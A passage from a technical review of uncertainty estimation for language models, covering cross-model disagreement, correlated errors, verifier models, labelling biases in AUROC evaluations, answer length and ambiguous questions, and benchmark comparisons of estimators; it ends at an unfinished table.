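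The number of correct answers a task allows doesn't by itself explain the gains on GSM8K and XSum. Each GSM8K problem has one correct result, but the average AUROC gain was only 0.034. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the encoder compared the whole text. XSum allows many good summaries, yet the gain was 0.104. Much of that gain came from models for which the spread of their own answers had been uninformative, such as Mistral, whose AUROC rose from 0.482 to 0.725.

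The encoder may also limit the benefit. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with an entailment model's probability on TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.857 for the total but barely changed for self-dissimilarity (0.774 and 0.769). Style probably differs more between models than within one model, so a measure that can ignore style should help more in the cross-model comparison.

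### Choosing the comparison models

The epistemic term is meant to compare the tested model with an ideal one. Since nobody has the ideal model, the comparison set has to stand in for it, and Hamidieh and colleagues give three conditions for this:

1. The models cover a range of plausible answers. If they all lean towards the tested model's answer, the term is too low.
2. The models are not near-copies of the tested model, which would repeat its errors.
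3. Each model has a weight that reflects how credible it is. Equal weights are suitable only if the models are about equally accurate.

In an experiment with Mistral that is relevant to the first condition, AUROC rose on almost all tasks as the set grew from two models to five, and the third model usually brought the largest gain. Each new model also added more answers, but extra answers from a single model had little effect on TriviaQA, so the added variety probably mattered more than the number of answers.

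To test the second condition, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with noisy copies of the model being tested. They kept the most important directions in each weight matrix and added random noise to the rest. These copies sometimes improved on self-dissimilarity, but less than models from other developers did. This agrees with the earlier evidence that variants of one trained network reveal less uncertainty than separately trained networks.

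The experiments met the third condition only on some tasks. All models had equal weight, but their accuracy ranged from 35% to 69% on GSM8K and from 12% to 48% on XSum. Llama was the most accurate on GSM8K, and the comparison with weaker models lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The total did worse than self-dissimilarity in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of those eight involved Llama. Unequal accuracy can't explain every case, since Llama's AUROC also fell from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-open, where its accuracy was in the middle of the group.

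A weaker comparison model can still improve uncertainty estimates. On TriviaQA, the total outperformed self-dissimilarity for Mistral even when the only comparison model had 43% as many parameters as Mistral, although larger and more capable comparison models helped more. Comparison models with seven to nine billion parameters also improved the estimates for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Models that share errors

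The first condition is the hardest to guarantee, because developers train their models on similar texts. As in a deep ensemble, if every model has learned the same false claim, the models won't disagree about it, as in the first row of the table of invented cases.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

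| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The agreement was above chance for 97.5% of the pairs on HELM and for all pairs on Hugging Face. A simple way to correct for chance is to assume that two models share an error on some fraction of these questions and choose at random on the rest. That fraction would be 40% on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face. Models may agree by chance less often on free-text answers, which allow many more errors than a list of options, but a common misconception could still lead them to the same wrong answer.

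Correlated errors make cross-model checks weaker but not useless. Suppose a second model is also wrong on 70 of the 100 questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same answer on 42% of those 70, the second model repeats the first model's error on about 30 questions and contradicts it on the rest of the 100. On about 40 of the questions where they disagree, the second model is wrong too, but a different wrong answer is just as useful as a correct one for detecting the first model's error.

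Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap in errors only a little. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, and a shared base architecture raised it by 8 points on Hugging Face. Some links between models are also hard to detect from public information. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

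More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the predicted agreement rises from 40% to 45%. Kim and colleagues note that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, using a different similarity measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

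Shared errors among accurate models are a serious problem for cross-model uncertainty, because these are the models a user would most want to include. But some of the agreement may come from faults in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models than of less accurate ones.

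Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend, with disagreement accounting for a growing share of the avoidable loss as models became larger. The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss on every token of ordinary text, mostly with models from the same family. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which is closer to detecting confident errors. The leaderboards Kim and colleagues used cover models from before mid-2025, so current models may agree more or less than those did.

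### A second model as verifier

A user can reduce the computation needed for comparison by asking a second model about only some of the answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that scores based on one model's consistency performed nearly as well as a classifier given the same information and trained on correctness labels. Better formulas for scoring the same samples could therefore improve performance only a little, but answers from a second model, the verifier, raised the achievable performance.

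Xue and colleagues first score the tested model's own consistency and call the verifier only if the score falls within an inconclusive range. They report that this kept detection performance high on question-answering benchmarks and greatly reduced computation.

Hamidieh and colleagues object that such a rule leaves unchecked the answers that most need checking. They found that cross-model disagreement is linked to error when a model's own answers vary little, and the link also held among the 5% of cases with the least self-dissimilarity. They saw a similar pattern on average within individual datasets, so the mixture of tasks can't fully explain it. A verifier that runs only when self-dissimilarity is between 0.2 and 0.6 doesn't check the confident error in the first table, whose self-dissimilarity is 0.05.

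The objection is to where the interval lies, not to the use of a verifier. A system could also check a random sample of the consistent answers, or all of them when an error would have serious consequences. The savings Xue and colleagues report suggest that confident errors did not dominate their benchmarks, but other tasks may contain more.

### Entropy over several models' answers

Other methods compare the models' probability distributions instead of the similarities between individual answers. *Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) proposes MUSE, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between models to select a well-calibrated subset, then combines that subset's predictions. On tasks with two possible outcomes, the combined predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than those of a single model or a plain average of all the models. These tasks don't require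 matching answers by meaning, so the results don't show how MUSE would handle free text.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights is the same as the ensemble disagreement already defined for deep ensembles. *CUSP* (2026) applies it to the meanings of answers from models that process both images and text.

The same quantity appears in Collaborative Entropy, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, define as the models' average semantic entropy plus their weighted average divergence from the mean:

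$$\mathrm{CoE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H(p_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here $p_i$ is model $i$'s distribution over meanings, $w_i$ is its weight and $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average distribution. With equal weights, the second term is the ensemble disagreement, so CoE equals $H(\bar{p})$, the semantic entropy of all the models' answers pooled together. As with the cosine version, the same total can come from different combinations of the two terms. If two models always answer 1889 and a third always answers 1887, CoE is 0.64 nats, all from the divergence. If each of the three models answers 1889 two-thirds of the time and 1887 one-third of the time, CoE is again 0.64 nats, but all from the models' own entropies.

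Sun and colleagues tested CoE on 200 TriviaQA questions with models of seven or eight billion parameters.

| Models | Score | AUROC | Accuracy when answering 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen | Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 62.5% |
| Llama and Qwen | CoE | 0.683 | 59.3% |
| Llama, Qwen and Mistral | Average semantic entropy | 0.687 | 39.4% |
| Llama, Qwen and Mistral | CoE | 0.772 | 39.4% |

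They conclude that the advantage of CoE grows with the number of models. But accuracy without any rejection fell from 57.5% to 37.5% when they added Mistral, so the two- and three-model results describe different sets of right and wrong answers. Selective accuracy also did not improve with the higher AUROC. They report average semantic entropy twice, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.687 in one place and 0.666 and 0.673 where it is listed as a component of CoE. The gain of 0.013 with two models is about as large as the larger of these two discrepancies.

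Sun and colleagues also use CoE to adjust the models' weights and report a 39% gain in accuracy. Their procedure first moves all of each model's probability to its most likely answer, then multiplies the model's weight by one minus its entropy. After the first step, every model's entropy is zero, so the weights never change and the adjustment as described can't explain the gain. Moving the probability also makes each model look certain without adding evidence about its answer.

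### Learning from the content of disagreement

A vote count ignores what the minority argued, so it treats all three-to-two splits alike, even when the reasons for disagreement are very different. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) trains a classifier to predict from the content of the disagreement whether the majority is right. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answer each question under different role prompts, such as one that asks for objections to the obvious answer. The same model then reads the five explanations and rates, among other things, how much evidence the two sides share, how late their reasoning diverges and how strong the minority's argument is. The classifier is a logistic regression that uses these ratings and the vote count.

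Jiang tested this on 2,750 yes/no and multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| Vote count and embedding features | 0.773 | 0.040 |
| One model call that reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| Vote count and rated content (DiscoUQ) | 0.802 | 0.036 |

The ratings improved the ranking more than the embedding features did. Seven measures of the explanations' positions in embedding space raised the AUROC by only 0.003 over the vote count. The better calibration is less surprising, because the trained classifiers learned from labelled answers and the vote count did not. The AUROC for the single model call is not directly comparable with the others, because it is based on that call's own answer, not the majority's. Jiang found that the regression transferred well. Its average AUROC was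 still 0.802 when it was trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth.

Role prompts vary the instructions but not the weights, so five copies of a model can share the same learned errors. Jiang therefore replaced two of the five Qwen copies with Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, the mixed group disagreed on fewer questions (49%, down from 54%), but its disagreement was more informative, with the AUROC of the vote count rising from 0.798 to 0.881. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes/no questions, the AUROC of the vote count rose from 0.647 to 0.675, but that of DiscoUQ fell from 0.706 to 0.687. The two Llama copies also had particular roles, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

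## What distorts tests of uncertainty estimators

An AUROC depends on the correctness labels as much as on the uncertainty score. For free text, a program usually assigns these labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. It may count shared words, compare embeddings or use a language model as judge. All these methods mislabel some answers, and the errors can favour one family of estimators over another. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often do not state their criterion for correctness, although researchers compare the results as if they shared one.

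### Random errors and shared errors

Labelling errors that are unrelated to the uncertainty scores do little harm to a comparison. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) derives this from the AUROC, which is computed over pairs of answers, one labelled right and one labelled wrong. Let $a$ be the share of "right" labels that are correct, $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are correct, and $A$ the true AUROC.

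- Both labels are correct with probability $ab$, and the score then orders the pair as the labels do with probability $A$.
- Both labels are incorrect with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the score then matches them with probability $1-A$.
- If only one label is incorrect, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the score matches the labels half the time.

Adding up the cases gives

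$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of the labels of each kind are correct, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.66. Both look worse than they are, but their order stays the same.

The derivation fails when the estimator's score and the labelling errors both depend on a common factor, such as answer length. Suppose six questions each have a one-word reference answer, and an answer is marked correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. An answer of $n$ words that contains the reference word scores $2/(n+1)$, so a correct answer passes with five words but fails with six. The table gives invented answers.

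| Answer | True label | Words | Word-overlap label | Meaning-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | right | 0.1 |
| 2 | right | 4 | right | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | 8 | wrong | 0.2 |
| 4 | wrong | 3 | wrong | 0.4 |
| 5 | wrong | 5 | wrong | 0.7 |
| 6 | wrong | 6 | wrong | 0.9 |

Using word count as the uncertainty score gives a true AUROC of 5/9 (0.56). With the word-overlap labels, this rises to 7/8 (0.88), while the AUROC of the meaning-based score falls from 8/9 (0.89) to 6/8 (0.75). A single mislabelled answer makes word count appear better than the meaning-based score, because the answer's length causes both the false label and the high word-count score. Random labelling errors at the same rate would have given 0.54 for word count and 0.79 for the meaning-based score.

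Santilli and colleagues conclude that the measured AUROC is too high if the labelling rule tends to pass wrong answers that have low uncertainty and fail right answers that have high uncertainty, and too low if the tendency is reversed. However, they show only that the AUROC is higher or lower than it would be with random labelling errors, which already pull it towards 0.5. Labelling errors can therefore favour one estimator over others even when its measured AUROC is below its true one. More test questions would not remove this bias.

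Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, could distort these tests, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce its answer's overlap with the reference.

### What changes with better labels

Santilli and colleagues tested eight estimators on four question-answering datasets with four models of about seven billion parameters, and varied only the labelling rule. The ranking of the estimators changed with the rule, and sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on hidden states moved the most.

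To find out which rules to trust, four people rated each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The two rules that agreed best with the ratings were a judge based on Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. Most rules based on word overlap or embeddings agreed poorly.

Much of the distortion came from the similarity threshold used to label answers correct or incorrect. Published tests have used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1. With a one-word reference, a correct four-word answer fails at a threshold of 0.5, while a correct 18-word answer passes at 0.1. The best threshold also varied between datasets, and embedding similarity was as sensitive to the choice of threshold as word overlap was.

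ROUGE-L recall avoids the dependence on length because it measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. It agreed with human judgments better than the other overlap rules did, but a model could score well by listing several answers that include the right one.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labels affects each estimator's AUROC. They labelled the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as judge. The table shows average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

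| Estimator | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Word-overlap labels mainly favoured the two measures computed from hidden states. With these labels, EigenScore is ahead of semantic entropy on both models, but with the judge's labels it falls behind by 0.074 on Llama and 0.056 on Mistral. Word overlap did not raise every score, since three of the five estimators did better with the judge's labels on Llama.

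The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. It was calculated by dividing the difference by the lower number. Relative to the original AUROC, the drop is 31%.

Janiak and colleagues compared the judge's labels and ROUGE's labels with human ratings of 200 Mistral answers. The judge's agreement score was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14. They deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the scores support choosing the judge but do not measure how often ROUGE mislabels an ordinary answer.

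Putting five example answers in the prompt made the models write more like the references. For effective rank on Llama, the gap between the two labels shrank from 0.127 to 0.029, which is further evidence that the format of the answers was part of the problem.

### Length as a bias and as a signal

Some estimators correlate strongly with answer length. Janiak and colleagues found that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. Perplexity's correlation was 0.84 on Llama but −0.42 on Mistral, so the direction of a length bias can depend on the model.

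They also used length itself as an uncertainty score. The next table uses the judge's labels and the prompts with examples, again averaged over three datasets.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the samples' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

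No length score beat semantic entropy on average, but the best one came within 0.022 of it on each model. The models differed in which length score was best, so a user would have needed labelled answers to pick it.

Santilli and colleagues found the opposite. Length scores were competitive under word-overlap and embedding labels but ranked last under judges. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, and their models tended to write more when they were wrong, perhaps because one error led them to elaborate further.

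Length can therefore be a real sign of error in one test and only appear to be one in another because the labels are bad. Either way, if an estimator does no better than a word count, the test gives no evidence that it measures anything besides length.

To isolate the artificial part, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The paper does not name the estimator. The AUROCs before repetition match those for perplexity on two datasets but not on SQuAD (0.842 against 0.516), so the size of the effect on SQuAD is uncertain.

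### Labels that suit an estimator

The choice of labelling rule can change which uncertainty measure wins a test. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. For each of 14 measures, they looked for the rule that favoured it most and counted how often it then ranked in the top three. They compared this with a baseline that averaged over several judges.

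With the most favourable rule, 13 of the 14 measures ranked in the top three more often. That frequency rose from 13% to 50% for the lowest token probability, from 13% to 44% for perplexity and from 31% to 56% for answer length. For G-NLL, which three of the paper's authors had proposed, it rose from 38% to 69%. A researcher who tries several rules in good faith and reports the clearest result could produce the same effect.

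Judges reduce this problem but make random and systematic errors too. Their labels vary with the prompt, the model and the random seed. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of an estimator's measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several combinations of judge and prompt, then averaging. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

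They also propose tests that need no judge:

- **Tasks with an exact check.** Unit tests can decide whether a program works, and simple code can check whether a text meets stated constraints. On the constrained texts, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of estimators from the exact check, because a valid text can differ completely from the reference.
- **Unanswerable questions.** A good uncertainty score should be higher for questions that have no answer in the supplied text or no agreed answer at all.
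- **Damaged inputs.** The researchers shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and tested whether uncertainty rose with the damage.

Tests that use unanswerable questions or damaged inputs avoid labelling errors because they measure whether a score responds to abnormal input. An estimator that does well on them may still miss wrong answers to ordinary questions. Length normalisation, for example, helped with damaged inputs but hurt in almost all the other tests.

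Ielanskyi and colleagues summarise many tests with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treat each combination of dataset and model as a game between two estimators, and the one with the better result wins. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The rating reflects how consistently an estimator wins but not by how much, since a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.1.

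### Questions with several right answers

Better judges cannot correct a reference list that omits valid answers. *A²Search* (2025) estimated how often this happens by automatically checking whether models' answers had supporting evidence. It found valid alternatives for 7.0% of questions in TriviaQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions and 14.7% in PopQA. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) puts the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA at about 16%. The two TriviaQA figures measure different things, because a question can be ambiguous even if no tested model gave a valid alternative.

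These gaps can create another shared error. If a question has five right answers and the reference lists only one, a model that spreads its samples over all five has high semantic entropy, and most of its answers are marked wrong. Semantic entropy then appears to detect errors the model did not make. With a complete list, the high entropy would be a false alarm, as in the Jane Austen example.

*MAQA* (2024), a benchmark that includes multi-answer questions, found lower AUROCs on those questions than on questions with one answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) estimated a true distribution over the answers by counting how often each answer appears together with the relevant facts in a body of text. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

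If $p^*$ is this distribution and $p$ is the model's distribution over meanings, they define the epistemic uncertainty as $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$. With only one right answer, this is simply $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$, and entropy is a useful guide to it for two reasons:

1. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.50 nats limits the right answer to a probability of about 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22 nats.
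2. Low entropy means that one answer has nearly all the probability. That answer may be wrong, but a model with a low average loss cannot make this error often. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 nats and 80% of the model's distributions have an entropy below 0.056. Then at least 86% of those give the right answer a probability of 0.99 or more.

Both arguments fail when several answers are right. Suppose the true distribution $p^*$ gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that matches it has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.06 nats but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89 nats. More generally, the same $p$ is perfect if it equals $p^*$ and badly wrong if the only right answer is the one it gives the lowest probability. No score computed from $p$ alone, including semantic entropy and the probability of the most likely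 meaning, can distinguish these cases.

Ensembles have the same difficulty. If one member always answers Elsa and another always answers Anna, their mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two members. But if the true distribution is split evenly between the two names, the average of their predictions matches it exactly.

Tomov and colleagues report that existing methods fell to nearly random performance on two datasets built this way, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but by their definition it has a large epistemic error because it leaves out Anna. That omission is acceptable to someone who needs one correct name, but a similar one would be unacceptable to someone who wants to know the range of suitable diabetes drugs. How often an answer appears in text is also an imperfect measure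 of how likely it should be.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) constructs the true distribution instead of estimating it. A program draws hidden facts about, for example, a paper submitted for peer review, and a fixed rule turns them into an outcome. The model reads a memo with only some of the facts, and the program computes the exact probability of the outcome given that memo.

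One memo has an acceptance probability of 0.86. A model that predicts 0.9 has a KL divergence from the truth of 0.008 nats, and one that predicts 0.5 has a divergence of 0.288. If the models were scored on a single observed outcome, the worse model would still score better 14% of the time, because a rejection penalizes a prediction of 0.9 more than one of 0.5.

Dai and colleagues tested the probabilities that 16 models reported for yes/no outcomes. They did not test sampling, embedding or ensemble scores. Their results show that noise in a finite set of outcomes can distort calibration tests. In two of the three simulated settings, an estimate of the largest calibration error across subgroups was above zero even for the true probabilities.

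### The same model behind the score and the label

Karimi and colleagues used embeddings for both the uncertainty score and the correctness labels, so their test could miss an encoder's errors. This can make the worse estimator appear better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates and gets 60 right. For 30 of the wrong answers, its samples differ completely, and for the other 10, they differ only in the final digit of a year. The encoder gives those years nearly identical embeddings, so an embedding score assigns these 10 questions the same low uncertainty as the 60 right answers. An entailment score correctly assigns all 40 wrong answers the same high uncertainty.

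| Score | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with the encoder's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding score | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Entailment score | 1.000 | 0.929 |

The encoder also labels the 10 wrong years as right, because they are close to the reference. The embedding score then looks perfect, and the entailment score seems to raise 10 false alarms.

A language model judge can cause the same circularity. If the judge also computes P(True), it may repeat its own mistakes. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be limited, because judges make relatively few errors. The judge also sees the reference answer, which should prevent many mistakes the model would make without it.

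Labeling errors can distort tests of trained classifiers more than tests of untrained estimators. If researchers train and test a classifier on labels from the same word-overlap rule, it can get a high AUROC by learning the rule's errors, such as a tendency to mark long correct answers wrong. How much human ratings help depends on the raters' instructions. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to compare answers with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a valid answer missing from the reference would still count as wrong.

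### Checks on a reported AUROC

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, built several safeguards into a test of 46 estimators. For one of their four datasets, they kept the original human-annotated responses, because new ones would have needed new labels, and ran the models over the existing text to recover the token probabilities. They also included the number of tokens as a baseline and calculated confidence intervals for the differences between estimators. The link between uncertainty and unsupported statements was often weak and varied widely between tasks and models, although all three models date from 2023.

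A reader can check any reported AUROC with a few questions:

- **How did the researchers label the answers?** A judge checked against people on the same kind of answer is better evidence than word overlap with a fixed threshold. The ranking should also survive a change of judge.
- **Does the score beat length?** The comparison should include the length of one answer and, for methods that sample, the average and spread of the lengths.
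- **Do the score and the label share a model?** If they do, a second set of labels from an unrelated model or from people should give a similar result.
- **How many wrong answers were there?** With 30 wrong and 70 right answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. For two estimators tested on the same questions, the interval that matters is the one for their difference.
- **Can the questions have several right answers?** If so, the reference should list them all, and results for single-answer questions should appear separately.
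- **Does the ranking lead to a usable threshold?** In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.77 on a set of science questions, but its threshold transferred poorly.

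## Token probabilities, sampling and embeddings compared

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own new estimators on models, questions and labels they chose themselves. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare existing estimators without adding a new one. Their top estimators differ because the ranking changes with the task, the model and whether the model reasons before it answers.

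Ou and colleagues tested 21 estimators on two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 164 Python programming problems (HumanEval), where unit tests checked the code. The estimators' overall ranking averages seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective prediction over the four small models.

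The degree and eigenvalue scores, which summarise how similar the sampled answers are, ranked best when the models gave only an answer. The sequence probability of a single answer came next, ahead of methods that prompt the model to evaluate its own answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four small models.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.684 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
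| Perplexity | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.538 |
| P(True) | 0.629 | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Semantic density | 0.754 | 0.527 | 0.535 |
| Degree score | 0.777 | 0.566 | 0.562 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.777 | 0.566 | 0.562 |

The better method on TriviaQA differed between model families, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-4B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.847 and the degree score 0.757. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 0.597 and 0.836.

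Ou and colleagues list the word-overlap versions of the degree and eigenvalue scores separately, so the other versions presumably use an entailment model, as in the original paper by Lin and colleagues. These scores are therefore not direct evidence for sentence embeddings. They did better than semantic entropy, which suggests that graded similarity works better than sorting answers into separate groups. The benchmark did not include semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU).

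Some of the published figures are inconsistent, which makes the overall ranking less certain than the individual AUROCs. On TriviaQA, the degree and eigenvalue scores have the same Brier score (17.18 ± 0.32) for both Llama models, although the models differ greatly in accuracy. On GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, P(True) ranked answers worse than chance, yet the answers it accepted had an average accuracy of 12.6%, compared with 2.1% for the degree score. A ranking that poor can't raise accuracy sixfold on the same answers, so the two accuracy figures probably come from different sets of answers.

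### Reasoning before the answer

Ou and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that asked each model to write out its reasoning first. This changed the order, as the results for Qwen3-4B show.

| Estimator | TriviaQA, answer only | TriviaQA, reasoning first | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.610 | 0.664 |
| Perplexity | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.454 | 0.601 |
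| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.862 | 0.511 | 0.735 |
| Semantic density | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.511 | 0.752 |
| Degree score | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.518 | 0.872 |

On TriviaQA, sequence probability went from the best of these five estimators to one of the worst, probably because the reasoning adds many tokens whose wording has little to do with the answer. If 200 reasoning tokens each have a probability of 0.95, they add 10.3 nats to the NLL, while a drop in the final answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 adds only 1.1. Ou and colleagues offer a related explanation, that reasoning gives sampling methods more material to compare, while single-answer methods can't use the differences between responses.

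The errors in the GSM8K columns also differ greatly. Judging from the published error figures, Qwen3-4B solved about 4% of the problems without reasoning and about 83% with it, so an estimator has to identify a few lucky successes in the first case and occasional mistakes in the second.

Five estimators designed for reasoning did poorly in this test, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62 for Qwen3-4B on the two tasks. BSDetector, which combines the consistency of sampled answers with the model's judgement of its own answer, had the best AUROC on GSM8K, 0.930.

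### Agreement and conflict between benchmarks

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators, using definitions from the open software library LM-Polygraph. Their four tasks were short factual answers, long encyclopedic answers, questions about things that do not exist, and RAGTruth, which tests whether a response is faithful to a supplied text. They used three models, for 12 combinations of task and model.

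Claim-conditioned probability and a version of CoCoA did well on average without large swings in rank. Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning of the claim, while CoCoA combines sequence probability with the similarity of sampled answers. Plain sequence probability had a comparable or higher average AUROC, but its rank varied more. Claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA share developers with LM-Polygraph, so their implementations may be unusually well tuned.

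Agnimo and colleagues measured how stable the rankings were with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of estimator pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When the task changed and the model stayed the same, $\tau$ was only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs kept their order. When the model changed and the task stayed the same, $\tau$ averaged 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, so about 84% of pairs kept their order. However, $\tau$ was much lower for RAGTruth (0.34) and for questions about nonexistent things (0.30). A test on the intended task is therefore more informative than a ranking from another task, even one for the same model.

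Ou and colleagues found that semantic entropy outperformed perplexity, but Li and colleagues found the reverse for a nearly identical model in their OpenHalDet benchmark. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.814 for semantic entropy and 0.606 for perplexity. For the instruction-tuned version, Li and colleagues reported 0.660 for semantic entropy and 0.712 for perplexity, averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

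The choice of labels may contribute to this conflict, since Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as judge, and the labelling rule can strongly affect perplexity's AUROC. But labels can't explain every reversal, because the ranking of sequence probability and the degree score reversed between Qwen and Llama within one study and dataset. Agnimo and colleagues also replaced their judge with another model, and the comparison between estimators barely changed. OpenHalDet also differs in its datasets and prompts, and its five samples per question give semantic entropy a coarse scale. Only a test that applies both sets of labels to the same answers could separate these causes.

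Another conflict looks more like a coding error. Eccentricity scores measure how spread out the sampled answers are in a similarity graph. One version was among the seven best estimators in the study by Agnimo and colleagues, but the version Ou and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.261 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Reversing the score's sign would give an AUROC of 0.739, so the sign may be wrong.

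The benchmarks show that asking a model to judge itself does not work reliably across models. On TriviaQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.858 for Qwen3-4B but 0.487 for Llama-3.2-3B. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found it informative for Llama-2-13B but not for the other two models.

### Short answers, long answers, reasoning and code

OpenHalDet covers the widest range of tasks. The table shows its AUROCs averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Here, SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to compare the main response with the samples. The last column shows SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled answers to predict correctness from the language model's hidden states.

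| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
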